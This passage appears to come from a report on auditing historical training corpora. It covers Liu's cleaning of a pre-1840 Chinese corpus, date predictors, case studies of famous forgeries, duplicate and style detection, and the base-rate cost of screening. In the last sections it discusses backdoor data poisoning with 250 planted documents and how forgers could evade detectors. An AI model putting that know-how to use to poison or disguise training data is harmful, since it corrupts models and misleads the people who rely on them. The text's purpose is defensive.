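Only about 1.5 percent of the resulting corpus came from the Qing dynasty, which took power in 1644, so in practice the corpus stopped almost two centuries early. It also contained material that was too late, including 2,633 uses of the reign name Guangxu (1875–1908) and 268 of the term "publishing house". A search for eight names or terms that point to a later date flagged 327 of the 11,980 training files. In 22 of them, these markers were dense enough to suggest that the whole work was late. When Liu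 gave the model trained on this corpus the Qing reign names up to the one current in 1840, it began to supply the next one, a sign that it had learned from the later material.

For the second attempt, Liu started again with 14,934 books and defined the cutoff by date of composition. A text written in 1700 qualifies even if the edition is from 1930. Luo and colleagues went by the year of printing, which excludes such editions and any notes in them, but also loses the old text. Liu's definition keeps the old text, and somebody then has to find the notes. The new procedure had five steps:

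1. Liu kept the texts from four large Buddhist and Daoist canons without dating them individually.
2. A modern language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sorted the other 9,643 books. It saw the title, the place in the collection's subject scheme, the length and the first 160 characters. It gave each book one of four labels: composed before 1840, composed later, modern critical edition, or undeterminable.
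3. A set of rules then overruled some of the "before 1840" labels. Liu dropped a book if it contained at least five late reign names or three citations of modern scholars, or if step 4 would have deleted a thousand or more of its paragraphs.
4. In the remaining books, a program deleted every paragraph that contained a reign name from 1851 or later, a publisher's name, a year in the Western calendar, a modern scholar's name or one of the stock phrases of modern textual editors. This removed 2.1 million characters from 797 books.
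5. Liu removed a book as a duplicate if at least 70 percent of its sampled clauses also occurred in a larger book already in the corpus.

| Result of steps 1 to 3 | Books | Characters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Canon, kept whole | 5,291 | 177 |
| Composed before 1840, kept | 8,359 | 1,173 |
| Composed later | 164 | 27 |
| Modern critical edition | 245 | 42 |
| Undeterminable | 825 | 43 |
| Labelled "before 1840" but dropped in step 3 | 50 | 51 |

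Step 5 removed 1,388 duplicates and left 12,262 books. The 50 books dropped in step 3 average about a million characters, compared with 140,000 for the books that passed. This difference makes sense because the first 160 characters reveal least about a very long compilation.

The "undeterminable" label was a sensible precaution. If the model had been forced to choose between earlier and later, it would have produced 825 guesses that looked just like its well-founded answers. Much of handwriting experts' advantage over novices likewise comes from giving no conclusion when the evidence is weak. But Liu left all 825 books out, and because poorly documented kinds of writing are the hardest to date, the finished corpus has less of them and leans towards official histories, commentaries on the classics and religious canons.

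The labels that look confident also deserve some doubt. The language model worked in 33 batches, and in six of them it labelled books by category rather than title by title. Liu did not compare its labels with existing databases of Chinese authors' dates, which would have been a useful check. A person inspected 150 books labelled "before 1840", most chosen from the riskiest parts of the collection, and found one probable error and one doubtful case. Liu then used these findings to write the rules in step 3, which catch both cases, so the sample can no longer be used to measure the corpus's error rate.

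### Searching for markers the cleaning did not use

Liu checked the new corpus by counting the same markers again. Occurrences of Guangxu fell from 2,633 to none, as did the 268 occurrences of "publishing house". Eight mentions of Yu Yue, a scholar who died in 1907, remained in modern editors' notes. The two characters of the reign name Tongzhi (1862–1874) still occurred together 2,317 times, but they also form an ordinary phrase, and every example Liu inspected was that phrase.

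These figures are almost no help in judging whether the corpus is clean. A program that deletes every paragraph containing "Guangxu" will leave a corpus without that word, however much other text from the reign remains. As Liu recognises, the count would only reveal a broken program.

Deleting by paragraph can even make late text harder to find. Suppose an editor wrote a six-paragraph preface in 1890 and gave the date only in the last paragraph. The program deletes that paragraph and keeps the other five, which contain no sign of their date.

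Liu therefore searched the finished corpus for held-out markers, ones that the cleaning had not used. This search found several kinds of late text:

- The reign-name rules began with 1851, so they missed the years from 1841 to 1850, when the Daoguang emperor was still on the throne. Fourteen dates from those years remained in 11 books, mostly in prefaces.
- Chinese writers often gave the year by its place in a repeating sixty-year cycle, with no reign name. Two books had colophons (notes added at the end of a text) from 1914 and 1921.
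- One medical classic retained 2,741 notes by its editor of 1924, and 38 books contained modern footnote markers.
- Fifteen notes by Japanese copyists and editors, dated between 1841 and 1928, remained in 14 files. Most of these files belonged to the Taishō canon, a Japanese edition of 1924–34 that step 1 had let through whole.
- At least four complete books appeared to be later than 1840. One mentions the Taiping war, which broke out in 1850.

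The four books amount to only 0.05 percent of the corpus, and Liu has no total for the rest. Even these four are uncertain. For two of them, the evidence is the date of printing or the compiler's lifetime, and neither establishes when the text was composed.

Someone who can read the passage needs to check held-out markers. The search for Japanese era names returned 44 matches, but 29 were either misreadings or Chinese era names written with the same characters, including one from the sixth century. A program that deleted every match would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time.

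A held-out marker can also be used only once. Liu's published scripts now include the missing rules, so the next audit will need new markers. A developer could plan for this by writing a long list of late names and terms, setting a random fifth aside, and building the rules from the rest. If the reserved terms occurred in 200 paragraphs before cleaning and 50 afterwards, the rules missed a quarter of that material. This estimate would still be optimistic, because it would not count late text that contains no marker from either list.

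Liu describes the corpus as "selected and cleaned for" the 1840 cutoff, with known exceptions. This description, which came from an audit of the text, is more accurate than saying that the model was trained on nothing later. None of the questions and measurements that Liu tried on the finished model would have revealed the remaining late passages.

### Later layers in genuine texts

Most of what the held-out markers found was later material attached to old books, the same problem as with the *Decretum*. In another project, a developer trained a small model of 30 million parameters on the part of Kanripo supposed to date from before 1424. Liu reports that the developer later found such material, an eighteenth-century editorial layer, in 19 percent of the documents.

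The catalogue dates of those documents may all be correct, because they apply to the works, which are from before 1424. But a model learns from everything in the file, including text that editors added later, so checking the catalogue dates more carefully would not have helped. The developer would have had to date the parts of each file separately, starting with the beginning and end, where editors usually put their additions.

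Some later layers cover an entire text. Twentieth-century editors added modern punctuation and paragraphs to every book in Lüshi-1840, so an examiner who rejected texts for modern punctuation would reject the whole corpus. Daizhige also distributes its texts in simplified characters, the script used in mainland China today. Liu used a program to convert them back to traditional script, and it sometimes chose the wrong character. For example, it wrote the word for "cloud" about 14,000 times where the text needed an old word for "says". Liu therefore claims the 1840 cutoff only for the wording, not for the spelling or punctuation.

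### How a statistical date predictor works

A list of markers works only if somebody has thought of the right words. A statistical date predictor learns from examples which features of prose go with which period, including differences too slight for a reader to notice. In an example from *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the heartbeat is the "real cause" of blood flow in an 1888 medical textbook and the "primary driver" in a modern language model's output. All these words existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" is rare before 1960.

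*Chronologic* tests how well language models can write as people did between 1831 and 1930. To score the answers, the team built a date predictor. They took 66,000 short passages, 2,000 for each decade, from 4,325 texts by human writers published from 1700 to 2020. No author appears in both the training and the test passages. Otherwise the predictor could have identified Dickens as the author of a passage and dated it from when he lived, without learning anything about the period.

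They then trained DeBERTa, a fairly small language model suited to classifying text, to assign a probability to each of 36 ten-year bins from 1680 to 2040. It might give 30 percent to one decade and 20 percent to the next. For a passage from 1883, the training target was a bell curve centred on that year with a standard deviation of 15 years, so the model was penalised only slightly for choosing a neighbouring decade but heavily for choosing the wrong century.

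The team measured the error of such a prediction with the continuous ranked probability score. For each year on the timeline, take the probability that the predictor gives to a date in or before that year, and compare it with the ideal value, which is 0 before the true date and 1 from the true date onwards. The score is the sum of the squared differences. If a passage is from 1880 and the predictor puts all its probability on 1907, the error is 27 years. If it puts half on 1880 and half on 1907, the difference is 0.5 for each of 27 years, so the error is 27 × 0.25, or about 7 years. The average error for test passages from 1831 to 1930 was 16.7 years.

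With an error of that size, a developer can distinguish 1850 from 1960 but not 1912 from 1920. The predictor could find a modern introduction in a Victorian book, particularly if the developer scored the book passage by passage and looked for a jump in the predicted date, but it could not enforce a 1913 cutoff for texts written close to that year.

Underwood and colleagues check how unusual a predicted date would be for a genuine text. They collected about 43,000 genuine passages, and they compare each doubtful text with those of about the same length published within ten years of its stated date. Length matters because the predictor is more precise with longer passages. The result is a percentile. Suppose a passage that should be from 1880 is predicted to be from 1907. This means very little if one comparable genuine passage in five comes out at least 27 years late, but it is a reason to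 look more closely if only one in a thousand does.

A developer can use the same calculation to decide how many mistaken flags on genuine texts to accept. Some writers' texts would be wrongly flagged more often than others. The sermons of a preacher who quotes the King James Bible on every page will probably look older than they are, and a genuine text by an unusually plain writer may look modern.

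People find this kind of dating hard too. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens asked three experts whether passages written by language models were plausible for 1914. The experts agreed about 79 percent of the time, but they called most passages plausible, so a good part of that agreement would be expected by chance. After correcting for chance, agreement was a moderate 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The experts often had to look things up before deciding.

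### A forger who knows the tests

In the three model-building projects just described, nobody is known to have tried to hide the late text. The House of Representatives mentioned the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in its journal, and a Chinese scholar signed and dated his colophon. Dating methods that work on such material may fail against a forger who has read about them.

The catalogue record offers the least protection, because anyone who uploads a file can usually enter any date. Liu's second step is harder to get past than a date field, but a forger who knew that the language model is given only the title and 160 characters could take care over only those. The later rules might still catch him if he mentioned a late reign. Since Liu publishes the scripts, the forger could run them on his own text first and remove whatever they found. Keeping some of the held-out markers private would make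 this harder, but other researchers could then not fully reproduce the audit.

Vocabulary tests are also easy to pass deliberately. To teach TypewriterLM to answer questions without picking up modern language, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers whose words came from a particular passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of common function words, and used a program to reject every answer that broke the rule. A forger could use a similar program to make sure a false letter contained no late words. An examiner could still detect the forgery if the letter used old words with later meanings or contained factual errors.

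Current language models can defeat the date predictor. In the results from *Chronologic*, the predictor dated answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, an average of 79 years too late. For GPT-6 Astra, which was given only a description of the period and the kind of writer, the average was 4 years, and its answers scored 99.3 out of 100 for matching the date pattern of genuine prose.

Fine-tuning gives a weaker model the same ability. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on about two thousand examples from books of 1905–1914. Their own date predictor then assigned the model's output nearly the same spread of dates as the real books. A later version, fine-tuned on about 200 passages, cost $29.50 to produce.

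Human readers did better than the predictor in that case because they could compare answers. The team showed experts four answers to the same question, one from a period source and three from language models, and asked which was authentic. The experts chose the real one 56 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent each. An examiner who was wrong 44 percent of the time would still be of limited use alone. Examiners also rarely have a genuine answer to the same question to compare with the doubtful one.

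Underwood and colleagues trained a second classifier for *Chronologic*, to separate human prose from machine imitations whatever their apparent date. It classified about 88 percent of test passages correctly. GPT-6 Astra scored only 24 out of 100 for sounding human, while a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 88. The team advises against giving this measure much weight because fine-tuning can raise the score so easily. The classifier might catch a forger who uses an ordinary chatbot's first draft, but probably not one who pays a little more to fine-tune a model.

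Fine-tuning improved GPT-4.1's style but led to more mistakes on other tasks. Its score fell from 69 to 63 on knowledge and inference questions, and from 66 to 39 on filling gaps in period texts. Even the strongest models exaggerate period features. They put "thee" and "thou" into dialogue where no one would have said them, and they make women improbably pious. On the questions that required writing a passage for a particular setting, the best model scored 72, while genuine answers average 90.

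Mistakes like these are of the same kind as the gold diadem and the class of consuls. An examiner needs to find only a few of them, so a forger has to get every such detail right. Software may help examiners find them. When Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models their own failed answers beside the genuine ones, the models rejected their own 71 to 84 percent of the time. But a forger with enough genuine text for comparison could use the same models to discard his worst drafts.

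## Comparing a text with other texts

A forger who removes every anachronistic word from a document may still have copied parts of it from another work, contradicted official records, or written in a style unlike the supposed author's. An examiner can find these faults only by comparing the document with other texts. Historians have long done this by hand, and software can now make some of the same comparisons across millions of documents, although it misses kinds of copying that a person would recognise immediately.

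### Copied passages in the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*

The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, first printed in the Russian Empire in 1903, is supposedly a record of Jewish leaders planning to rule the world. In August 1921 Philip Graves, the Constantinople correspondent of *The Times*, showed that whoever wrote it had copied much of it from Maurice Joly's *Dialogue in Hell Between Machiavelli and Montesquieu*, an 1864 French satire of Napoleon III. Joly's Machiavelli explains how a modern despot could control the press and the public finances, and the book never mentions Jews.

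Graves printed passages from Joly's book and the *Protocols* side by side. Joly's Machiavelli says that his press will have a hundred arms, like the god Vishnu, and will reach every shade of opinion. The leaders in the *Protocols* plan newspapers with a hundred hands, also like Vishnu, for every shade of opinion. The historian Norman Cohn later counted more than 160 borrowed passages, which make up about two-fifths of the *Protocols*.

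Two writers on despotism might both discuss censorship, but they are unlikely to both mention Vishnu independently. Joly's book had been in print for almost forty years when the *Protocols* appeared, so it was easy to tell who had copied whom. Even if both writers had used some older, lost work, the *Protocols* could not be the record of a real meeting, because people at a meeting don't speak in paragraphs from a book about someone else.

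Copying is not always a sign of forgery. Medieval clerks copied formulas from one charter to the next, and a charter without them would look suspicious. An examiner therefore has to consider whether an honest writer of such a document would have copied such a passage.

Graves also needed Joly's book, which was obscure by 1921, and he had it only because a Russian émigré noticed the resemblance and supplied a copy. A web corpus could easily contain many copies of the *Protocols* and none of the *Dialogue*, and a program that searched it for the source would not find it.

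### A missing letter in the Gospel of Jesus' Wife

In September 2012 Karen King, a historian at Harvard Divinity School, announced the discovery of a small papyrus fragment in Coptic, the language of early Egyptian Christians. It included the words "Jesus said to them, 'My wife...'". King then commissioned laboratory tests, and the first results seemed to support the fragment's authenticity. Radiocarbon dating put the papyrus between 659 and 869, later than King had proposed but still old, and the ink resembled ancient carbon inks. However, dealers sell blank scraps of old papyrus, and anyone can make carbon ink from an ancient recipe.

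The text was more revealing. Andrew Bernhard (2015) argues in *The Gospel of Jesus' Wife* that a forger assembled it from words and short phrases in the Gospel of Thomas, a collection of sayings of Jesus whose Coptic version survives in a single manuscript. He thinks the forger used Michael Grondin's online edition, which gives the Coptic line by line with an English translation. In *Back to the Forgery of the Gospel of Jesus' Wife*, a post on the biblical scholar Bart Ehrman's blog, Bernhard says the forger needed to do little more than cut and paste, switch a few pronouns (changing "he" to "she" in Coptic takes one letter), and add the Coptic for "Mary" and "my wife".

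The first line of the fragment includes the phrase "my mother gave me life" but lacks the *m* that normally marks "life" as the object of the verb. The manuscript of Thomas has this letter, as does every version of Grondin's edition since 1997 except a 2002 PDF, which apparently omits it by accident. The fragment also splits a word between two lines at the same place as the manuscript.

A shared mistake like this is much better evidence of copying than shared words are. Two writers may use the same words because they describe the same event or know the same stock phrase, but they have no common reason to make the same odd mistake. Suppose half of all writers on a subject would use a certain phrase, and one in a thousand would make a certain error. Finding the phrase in two texts can at most double the odds that one writer copied the other, while finding the error can multiply those odds by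 up to a thousand.

The calculation depends on how rare the error is. King replied that private letters from the fourth century contain four similar omissions, so an ancient scribe might have omitted the letter too. These examples weaken the evidence from the missing *m*, but they don't explain why the omission occurs in a phrase shared with Thomas that is missing the same letter in a modern PDF. Bernhard lists five suspicious features in all. He also found signs of Grondin's edition in the English translation that the owner gave King.

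A copied error can also show when a forgery was made. If the letter is missing because the forger copied the PDF, he was working in 2002 or later, which no test of the papyrus could have shown. In 2016 the journalist Ariel Sabar traced the fragment to Walter Fritz, a former Egyptology student living in Florida, and King conceded that the evidence pointed towards forgery. Fritz denies having made it.

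Scanning errors in a training corpus could be used in the same way. If two supposedly separate transcripts of an old letter contain the same strange misreading, one probably derives from the other, or both come from the same scan. A misreading that OCR programs often make, such as "modem" for "modern", is weak evidence of where either file came from.

### How software finds near-duplicates

The software that developers use to find near-copies starts by cutting each text into overlapping runs of words. For example, two versions of a sentence from a charter might read "the king gave the land to the abbey in perpetuity" and "the king gave the land to the bishop in perpetuity". Each version has eight three-word runs, starting with "the king gave", "king gave the" and "gave the land". The first five are the same in both, and the last three differ because each contains "abbey" or "bishop".

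Jaccard similarity is the number of runs that two texts share, divided by the total number of distinct runs across both. Here that is 5 divided by 11, or about 0.45. Identical sentences would score 1, so changing one word in ten has more than halved the score. The effect is especially strong in a short text, but it also explains why scattered OCR errors can make two scans of the same book look less alike than they are.

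Storing and comparing every run in a large corpus would take too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. The program gives each run a number that looks random but is always the same for that run, and keeps only the lowest number in each text. In the charter example, each of the 11 runs is equally likely to get the lowest number. If one of the five shared runs gets it, the program keeps the same number for both texts; otherwise it keeps different numbers. The chance of a match is therefore 5 in 11, which is the Jaccard similarity.

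The program repeats this with, say, 128 different sets of numbers and counts the matches. It should find about 58 matches for the charter sentences. A whole book takes up only 128 numbers this way, and the estimate of similarity is usually within 0.09 of the true value.

A million documents still make about 500 billion pairs. To avoid checking them all, the program can divide the 128 numbers into 16 groups of eight and compare two documents only if they agree on every number in at least one group. Two documents with similarity *s* have a 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁶ chance of being compared, which is about 95 percent for a similarity of 0.8 and about 3 percent for the charter sentences.

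These settings work well for removing repeats, which is nearly always what developers want. Developers seldom use the results to find out whether one text derives from another, and settings this strict would miss much of the evidence. Looser settings would find more of it but produce more pairs to check. Before deleting any matching documents, a developer could also list them with their stated authors and dates. A letter dated 1850 that shares long passages with a novel first published in 1950 would then be easy to find. Many other matches would have innocent explanations, such as quotations, hymns and legal formulas.

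Jaccard similarity is a poor measure when one text is much longer than the other. If a forger copies a 500-word letter from a 100,000-word book, the two have a similarity of about 0.005, although the whole letter is in the book. A better measure is the share of the shorter text's runs that occur in the longer one, which in this case is 100 percent. Liu's rule for removing duplicate Chinese books similarly uses the share of a book's clauses found in a larger book.

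Translation is a more serious obstacle. Joly wrote in French and the *Protocols* appeared in Russian, so a program that searches for shared runs of words would find almost nothing. Translating both into English would not help much, because two translators rarely choose the same words for long. An embedding model, which turns passages of similar meaning into similar lists of numbers, might do better. It could match the two mentions of Vishnu, but it would also match many passages that merely discuss censorship, and somebody would have to read them to rule them out.

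### The uranium letters from Niger

A forger can avoid copying and still get the facts wrong. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about a supposed agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. In February the United States passed the documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectors.

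On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. His statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, explains that inspectors compared the documents' form, contents and signatures with genuine letters from the Niger government offices that had supposedly written them.

Some of the mistakes could be found with only a calendar or a list of ministers. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Another cited an outdated legal provision. CNN (2003) reported that a letter dated October 2000 was on paper from a military government of the 1980s and had the signature of a man who had left office as foreign minister more than a decade earlier. A wrong weekday is weak evidence of forgery because honest clerks make that mistake too, but a former minister's signature on a new official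 letter is much harder to explain.

Four days after ElBaradei spoke, the CIA accepted his conclusion in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003). It added that American officials had expressed doubts about the documents when handing them over. The State Department's intelligence bureau had already warned other agencies in October. Checking the documents was quick once somebody decided to do it, but the CIA's weapons analysts took months to obtain copies and kept citing the uranium deal in the meantime.

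### Counting independent witnesses

The CIA had another reason to believe in the deal. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service had sent it three reports on the agreement, one of which gave what was supposedly the exact text. When the documents turned up, they seemed to confirm the reports. The CIA later concluded that the reports had been based on the same forgeries, and withdrew all three.

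Suppose a report is four times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false, and that the odds of the claim being true start at 1 to 10. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, which makes the claim about 86 percent likely. If two of the reports only copy the third, the odds rise by a factor of just 4, and the claim is about 29 percent likely. An analyst who mistakes the copies for independent reports will be confident in a claim that is probably false.

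Intelligence agencies made a similar mistake about Iraq's supposed biological weapons. An informant code-named Curveball was the source of almost 100 reports on mobile weapons laboratories. The CIA eventually judged all of these reports fabricated. Three other informants had seemed to support him with one report each, but one of them later took back his story, and American intelligence had already identified another as a fabricator.

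Establishing whether two sources are independent can be hard. The British government maintained that it had other evidence of Iraq's interest in uranium, and an official British review in 2004 called the government's claim well founded. That same year, the IAEA said it had received no evidence that appeared to be based on anything other than the forged documents. The forgery shows that the documents cannot support the claim, but it does not show that Iraq never sought uranium.

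The same problem arises when a program counts how many documents in a corpus agree. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents for each false claim from a single description of an imaginary world. A program that counted documents would find 40,000 sources when there was only one. Near-duplicate detection would probably not group them, because a language model can easily state the same claim in different words. Shared errors might help identify related documents, as would records of who produced each document and when. A developer could then count each group of related documents once.

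### Checking facts with AI agents

An AI agent, a language model that can search and use other software over many steps, could check facts in far more documents than an archive's staff have time for. It would look up the name, office and date from the supposed foreign minister's letter in a list of Niger's ministers, and return the relevant entry so that a person could confirm the result. It would need only a short calculation to check the weekday.

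The agent should be allowed to give no verdict, as the model that sorted Liu's Chinese books was. Most people who wrote letters in 1850 never held an office, so a name's absence from a directory is weak evidence of anything.

The agent's choice of sources also matters. On the open web, it may find the forged claim repeated on dozens of sites and report that it is well supported. Reference works are safer but not always independent of the forger. Thomas Wise, for example, listed his own forged pamphlets in his bibliographies. The agent may also confuse two people with the same name. A developer could measure such mistakes by changing a date or an official's title in half of a set of genuine letters, then counting how many changes the agent finds and how many unaltered letters it rejects.

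Even a perfect agent would have accepted a forged Niger letter that had the right minister and the right weekday, and a forger could use the same agent to get both details right.

### Measuring style with Burrows's Delta

Many documents contain no facts that anyone can check, but an examiner may still be able to compare their style with the supposed author's. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, relies mostly on common words such as "the" and "of". Writers use these words without much thought, and how often they appear depends less on the subject than it does for most nouns. For example, Alexander Hamilton and James Madison were each said to have written the same 12 of the *Federalist* essays of 1787–88. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace concluded that Madison had written all 12, partly because Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand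 words and Madison hardly ever used it.

Delta, a widely used method that the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002, measures how much two texts differ in their use of common words. The examiner counts how often each word appears in the doubtful text and in genuine texts by each candidate, then divides each difference in frequency by the word's standard deviation, a measure of how much its frequency usually varies between writers. This stops very common words from dominating the result. Delta is the average of these scaled differences, ignoring their signs. The table uses invented frequencies per thousand words.

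| Word | Standard deviation | Doubtful text | Writer A | Writer B | Scaled difference from A | Scaled difference from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10 | 70 | 65 | 50 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| of | 5 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| and | 4 | 26 | 24 | 32 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Delta (average)** | | | | | **0.67** | **1.83** |

The doubtful text is closer to A. A real comparison would compare the frequencies of a hundred or more words, usually in several thousand words of text from each writer, because frequencies in a short letter vary too much by chance.

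Some candidate always has the lowest Delta, even if none of the candidates wrote the text, so a comparison with only A and B would attribute a forgery by C to one of them. An examiner can partly guard against this by measuring how much A's genuine texts differ from one another. If they typically have a Delta of 0.4, a score of 0.67 is not very reassuring. Differences in genre can also outweigh differences between writers, and an editor or translator may have changed the common words throughout. As with handwriting, the result is worthless if the exemplars are forged.

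For training data, comparing doubtful documents with each other may be more useful. If 30 letters supposedly by different officials are more alike in style than letters by different people usually are, one person may have written them all. Lewis reported that the forger at Kew used four typewriters for 29 documents. The forger's use of common words might have been just as consistent, although many official letters are too short and formulaic for this comparison to work well.

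### Detecting machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text also compare style, but with the output of language models in general. People are often bad at recognizing such text without help. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which more than 130 participants identified AI-generated text correctly 24 percent of the time, which is worse than chance if they were choosing between "human" and "machine".

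Some detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others measure surprisal, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. If a model gives the next word a probability of 1 in 8, the word has a surprisal of 3 bits. Machine-written text tends to have low surprisal because models mostly generate words to which they assign a high probability. But some human text is predictable too, so a detector called Binoculars divides the text's surprisal by a baseline, which is the average surprisal that one model assigns to another model's predictions for the same text. It labels a text as machine-written if the result falls below a threshold. This method could mislabel famous old texts, since a model trained on thousands of copies of the Gettysburg Address will assign it very low surprisal.

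A newer approach is to ask a strong general-purpose model who wrote the text. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI Author* (2026), the best commercial models now match detectors trained for the purpose and clearly beat models with downloadable weights. Across 61 models, accuracy correlated with general ability at 0.94, so detection may keep improving as general-purpose models do, without special effort.

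The same paper reports false positive rates near zero for these models, based on 9,687 English documents that the researchers were confident people had written. This is a strong result, but a detector that made no mistakes on 9,687 documents could still have a true false positive rate of about 1 in 3,200, which would mean many human-written documents wrongly flagged in a large corpus. The rate also rose on newer articles, though some of the extra flags may have been correct, because nobody could verify who had written them.

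*Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* notes that earlier studies generally found detectors less effective after someone paraphrased the text or deliberately added errors to it. Adding errors could be particularly effective in a corpus of old books, where false OCR mistakes would make a machine-written diary look more like a scan and might also make it harder to detect.

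*ARB* (2026), a benchmark for comparing detectors, separates three kinds of text: text a model wrote freely, human text a model rewrote, and machine text a model rewrote. It keeps each detector's settings the same throughout. This is fairer than adjusting the threshold for each kind of text, because a developer with an unlabelled corpus cannot know which adjustment to make.

Researchers also disagree about what to call text that a person wrote and a model edited. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text as AI-assisted only after the editing passes a threshold, while some benchmarks set the boundary elsewhere. A developer who wants only human wording needs a stricter definition than one who wants to know whether a letter came from a real person.

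### What detector scores mean for new material

The results most relevant to historical text come from the classifier in *Chronologic* that separates human prose from machine imitations. Underwood and colleagues trained it on 29,000 genuine passages and on imitations that language models made by paraphrasing old prose, filling gaps in it or continuing it. They removed punctuation that might give the imitations away and matched the two groups in passage length. They then tested the classifier on the output of models not used in training, including some from new model families.

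It classified 90.1 percent of these passages correctly, slightly more than on its ordinary test set. Its AUROC was 0.964, which means that, given a random genuine passage and a random imitation, the detector has a 96.4 percent chance of rating the genuine one as more likely to be human. Guessing would score 0.5.

Evidently, neither an unfamiliar model nor old vocabulary is enough to defeat this detector. Talkie's imitations scored only about 32 out of 100 for sounding human, although the detector had seen some of talkie's writing in training. Only the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored above 33 in the comparison, so the figure of 90.1 percent is a poor guide to how the detector would do against a forger who fine-tunes a model.

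The AUROC is also easy to misread, because it measures how well the detector ranks pairs of passages, while a developer has to choose a threshold and apply it to each passage. At the threshold used for the accuracy figures, the detector misclassified one passage in ten. In a collection with very few machine-written passages, most of the passages it flagged could be genuine.

All these figures come from English prose of 1831 to 1930, mostly from printed books. They may not apply to Polish newspapers, a soldier's letters, or pages with heavy OCR damage. A developer can measure false positives on such material by running the detector on transcripts made before 2020. Almost none of that text could have come from a capable language model, so nearly every flag would be a mistake. Measuring how many forgeries the detector misses is harder, because it requires examples of forgeries. The developer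 could make some with current models, including fine-tuned ones, but would have to repeat the test whenever a better model came out.

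## What checking costs at the scale of a corpus

Historians and forensic examiners developed most of their tests for single documents that someone already had reason to doubt. A developer would run them on a whole corpus, in which nearly every document may be genuine. A positive result would then be more likely to be a false alarm.

### Looking for 250 documents in a billion

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents in a corpus of a billion, and an automatic test catches 95 percent of planted documents but wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine ones. Souly and colleagues created a working backdoor with 250 documents. The corpus size and both error rates are illustrative.

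The test catches about 238 of the planted documents, but it also flags 1 percent of the genuine ones, or about 10 million, so only about one flag in 42,000 is correct. If a person needs half an hour to review each flag (also an illustrative figure), the review takes 5 million hours, or a year's work for 2,500 people. Half an hour is optimistic for a hard case, since Yale's scientists spent at least 100 hours on the Vinland Map.

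Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all documents that are planted. Let *s* be the share of planted documents that the test catches, and *f* the share of genuine ones it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is then

*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When this test flags a document, the odds that it is planted rise by a factor of *s*/*f*, which is 95. Odds of 1 to 4 million become about 1 to 42,000. The table shows the same test's results at other base rates.

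| Share of documents that are planted | Genuine documents flagged for each planted one caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 million | 42,000 | 0.002% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 105 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 91% |

Forensic examiners mostly work near the bottom of this table. Audrey Giles examined five papers from Kew that a journalist already suspected, and all five were forged. A test that works well in such cases can be nearly useless on a whole corpus.

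The same problem arises when governments use lie detectors to look for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a test that identifies half of all liars. If half of the people tested are lying, 81 percent of those who fail are liars, but if one in 1,000 is lying, only 0.4 percent are. The council found that the number of false accusations per liar caught depended more on the proportion of liars among those tested than on the test's accuracy or the threshold for failing it.

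Raising the threshold reduces false accusations, but the test then misses most of the spies. The council accepted that such a lenient test might still deter people from spying. A similarly lenient check on documents would probably deter few people from poisoning a corpus, because an anonymous uploader who is caught can open another account.

### Improving the test

Making the test more sensitive would hardly help, because even if it caught all 250 planted documents, it would still flag 10 million genuine ones. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate is also what limits the usefulness of software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors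 still raised a false alarm about once in 100 cases, with only rare exceptions achieving once in 1,000.

For half the flags in the billion-document corpus to be correct, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one in 4 million genuine documents. The strongest evidence so far for the best detectors of machine-written text shows only that their error rate is no higher than about 1 in 3,200. A test with that error rate would wrongly flag about 310,000 genuine documents. To show that a test stays below one error in 4 million, a developer would need to run it on about 12 million documents known to be genuine without a single wrong flag.

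Combining tests is more promising. Suppose a document is reviewed only if it fails three tests, each with the original error rates. If the tests' mistakes are unrelated, together they flag about 1,000 genuine documents and 214 planted ones, so more than one flag in six is correct. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same trade-off in mass surveillance, where requiring more matching features sharply reduces false alarms but also misses some real targets. But the tests' mistakes are often related. Heavy OCR damage, for example, could cause errors in a date predictor, a style comparison and a detector of machine-written text at the same time.

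The reviewers may also be able to stop early. A backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues built needs the same trigger phrase in every planted document, so a reviewer who recognises one such document can search the corpus for the rest. With 238 planted documents scattered at random among 10 million flags, reviewers would reach the first after about 42,000 documents on average, which would take 21,000 hours instead of 5 million. The shortcut fails if the reviewer mistakes the trigger for an OCR error, or if the forgeries make the same false claim in different words.

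### What a random audit can show

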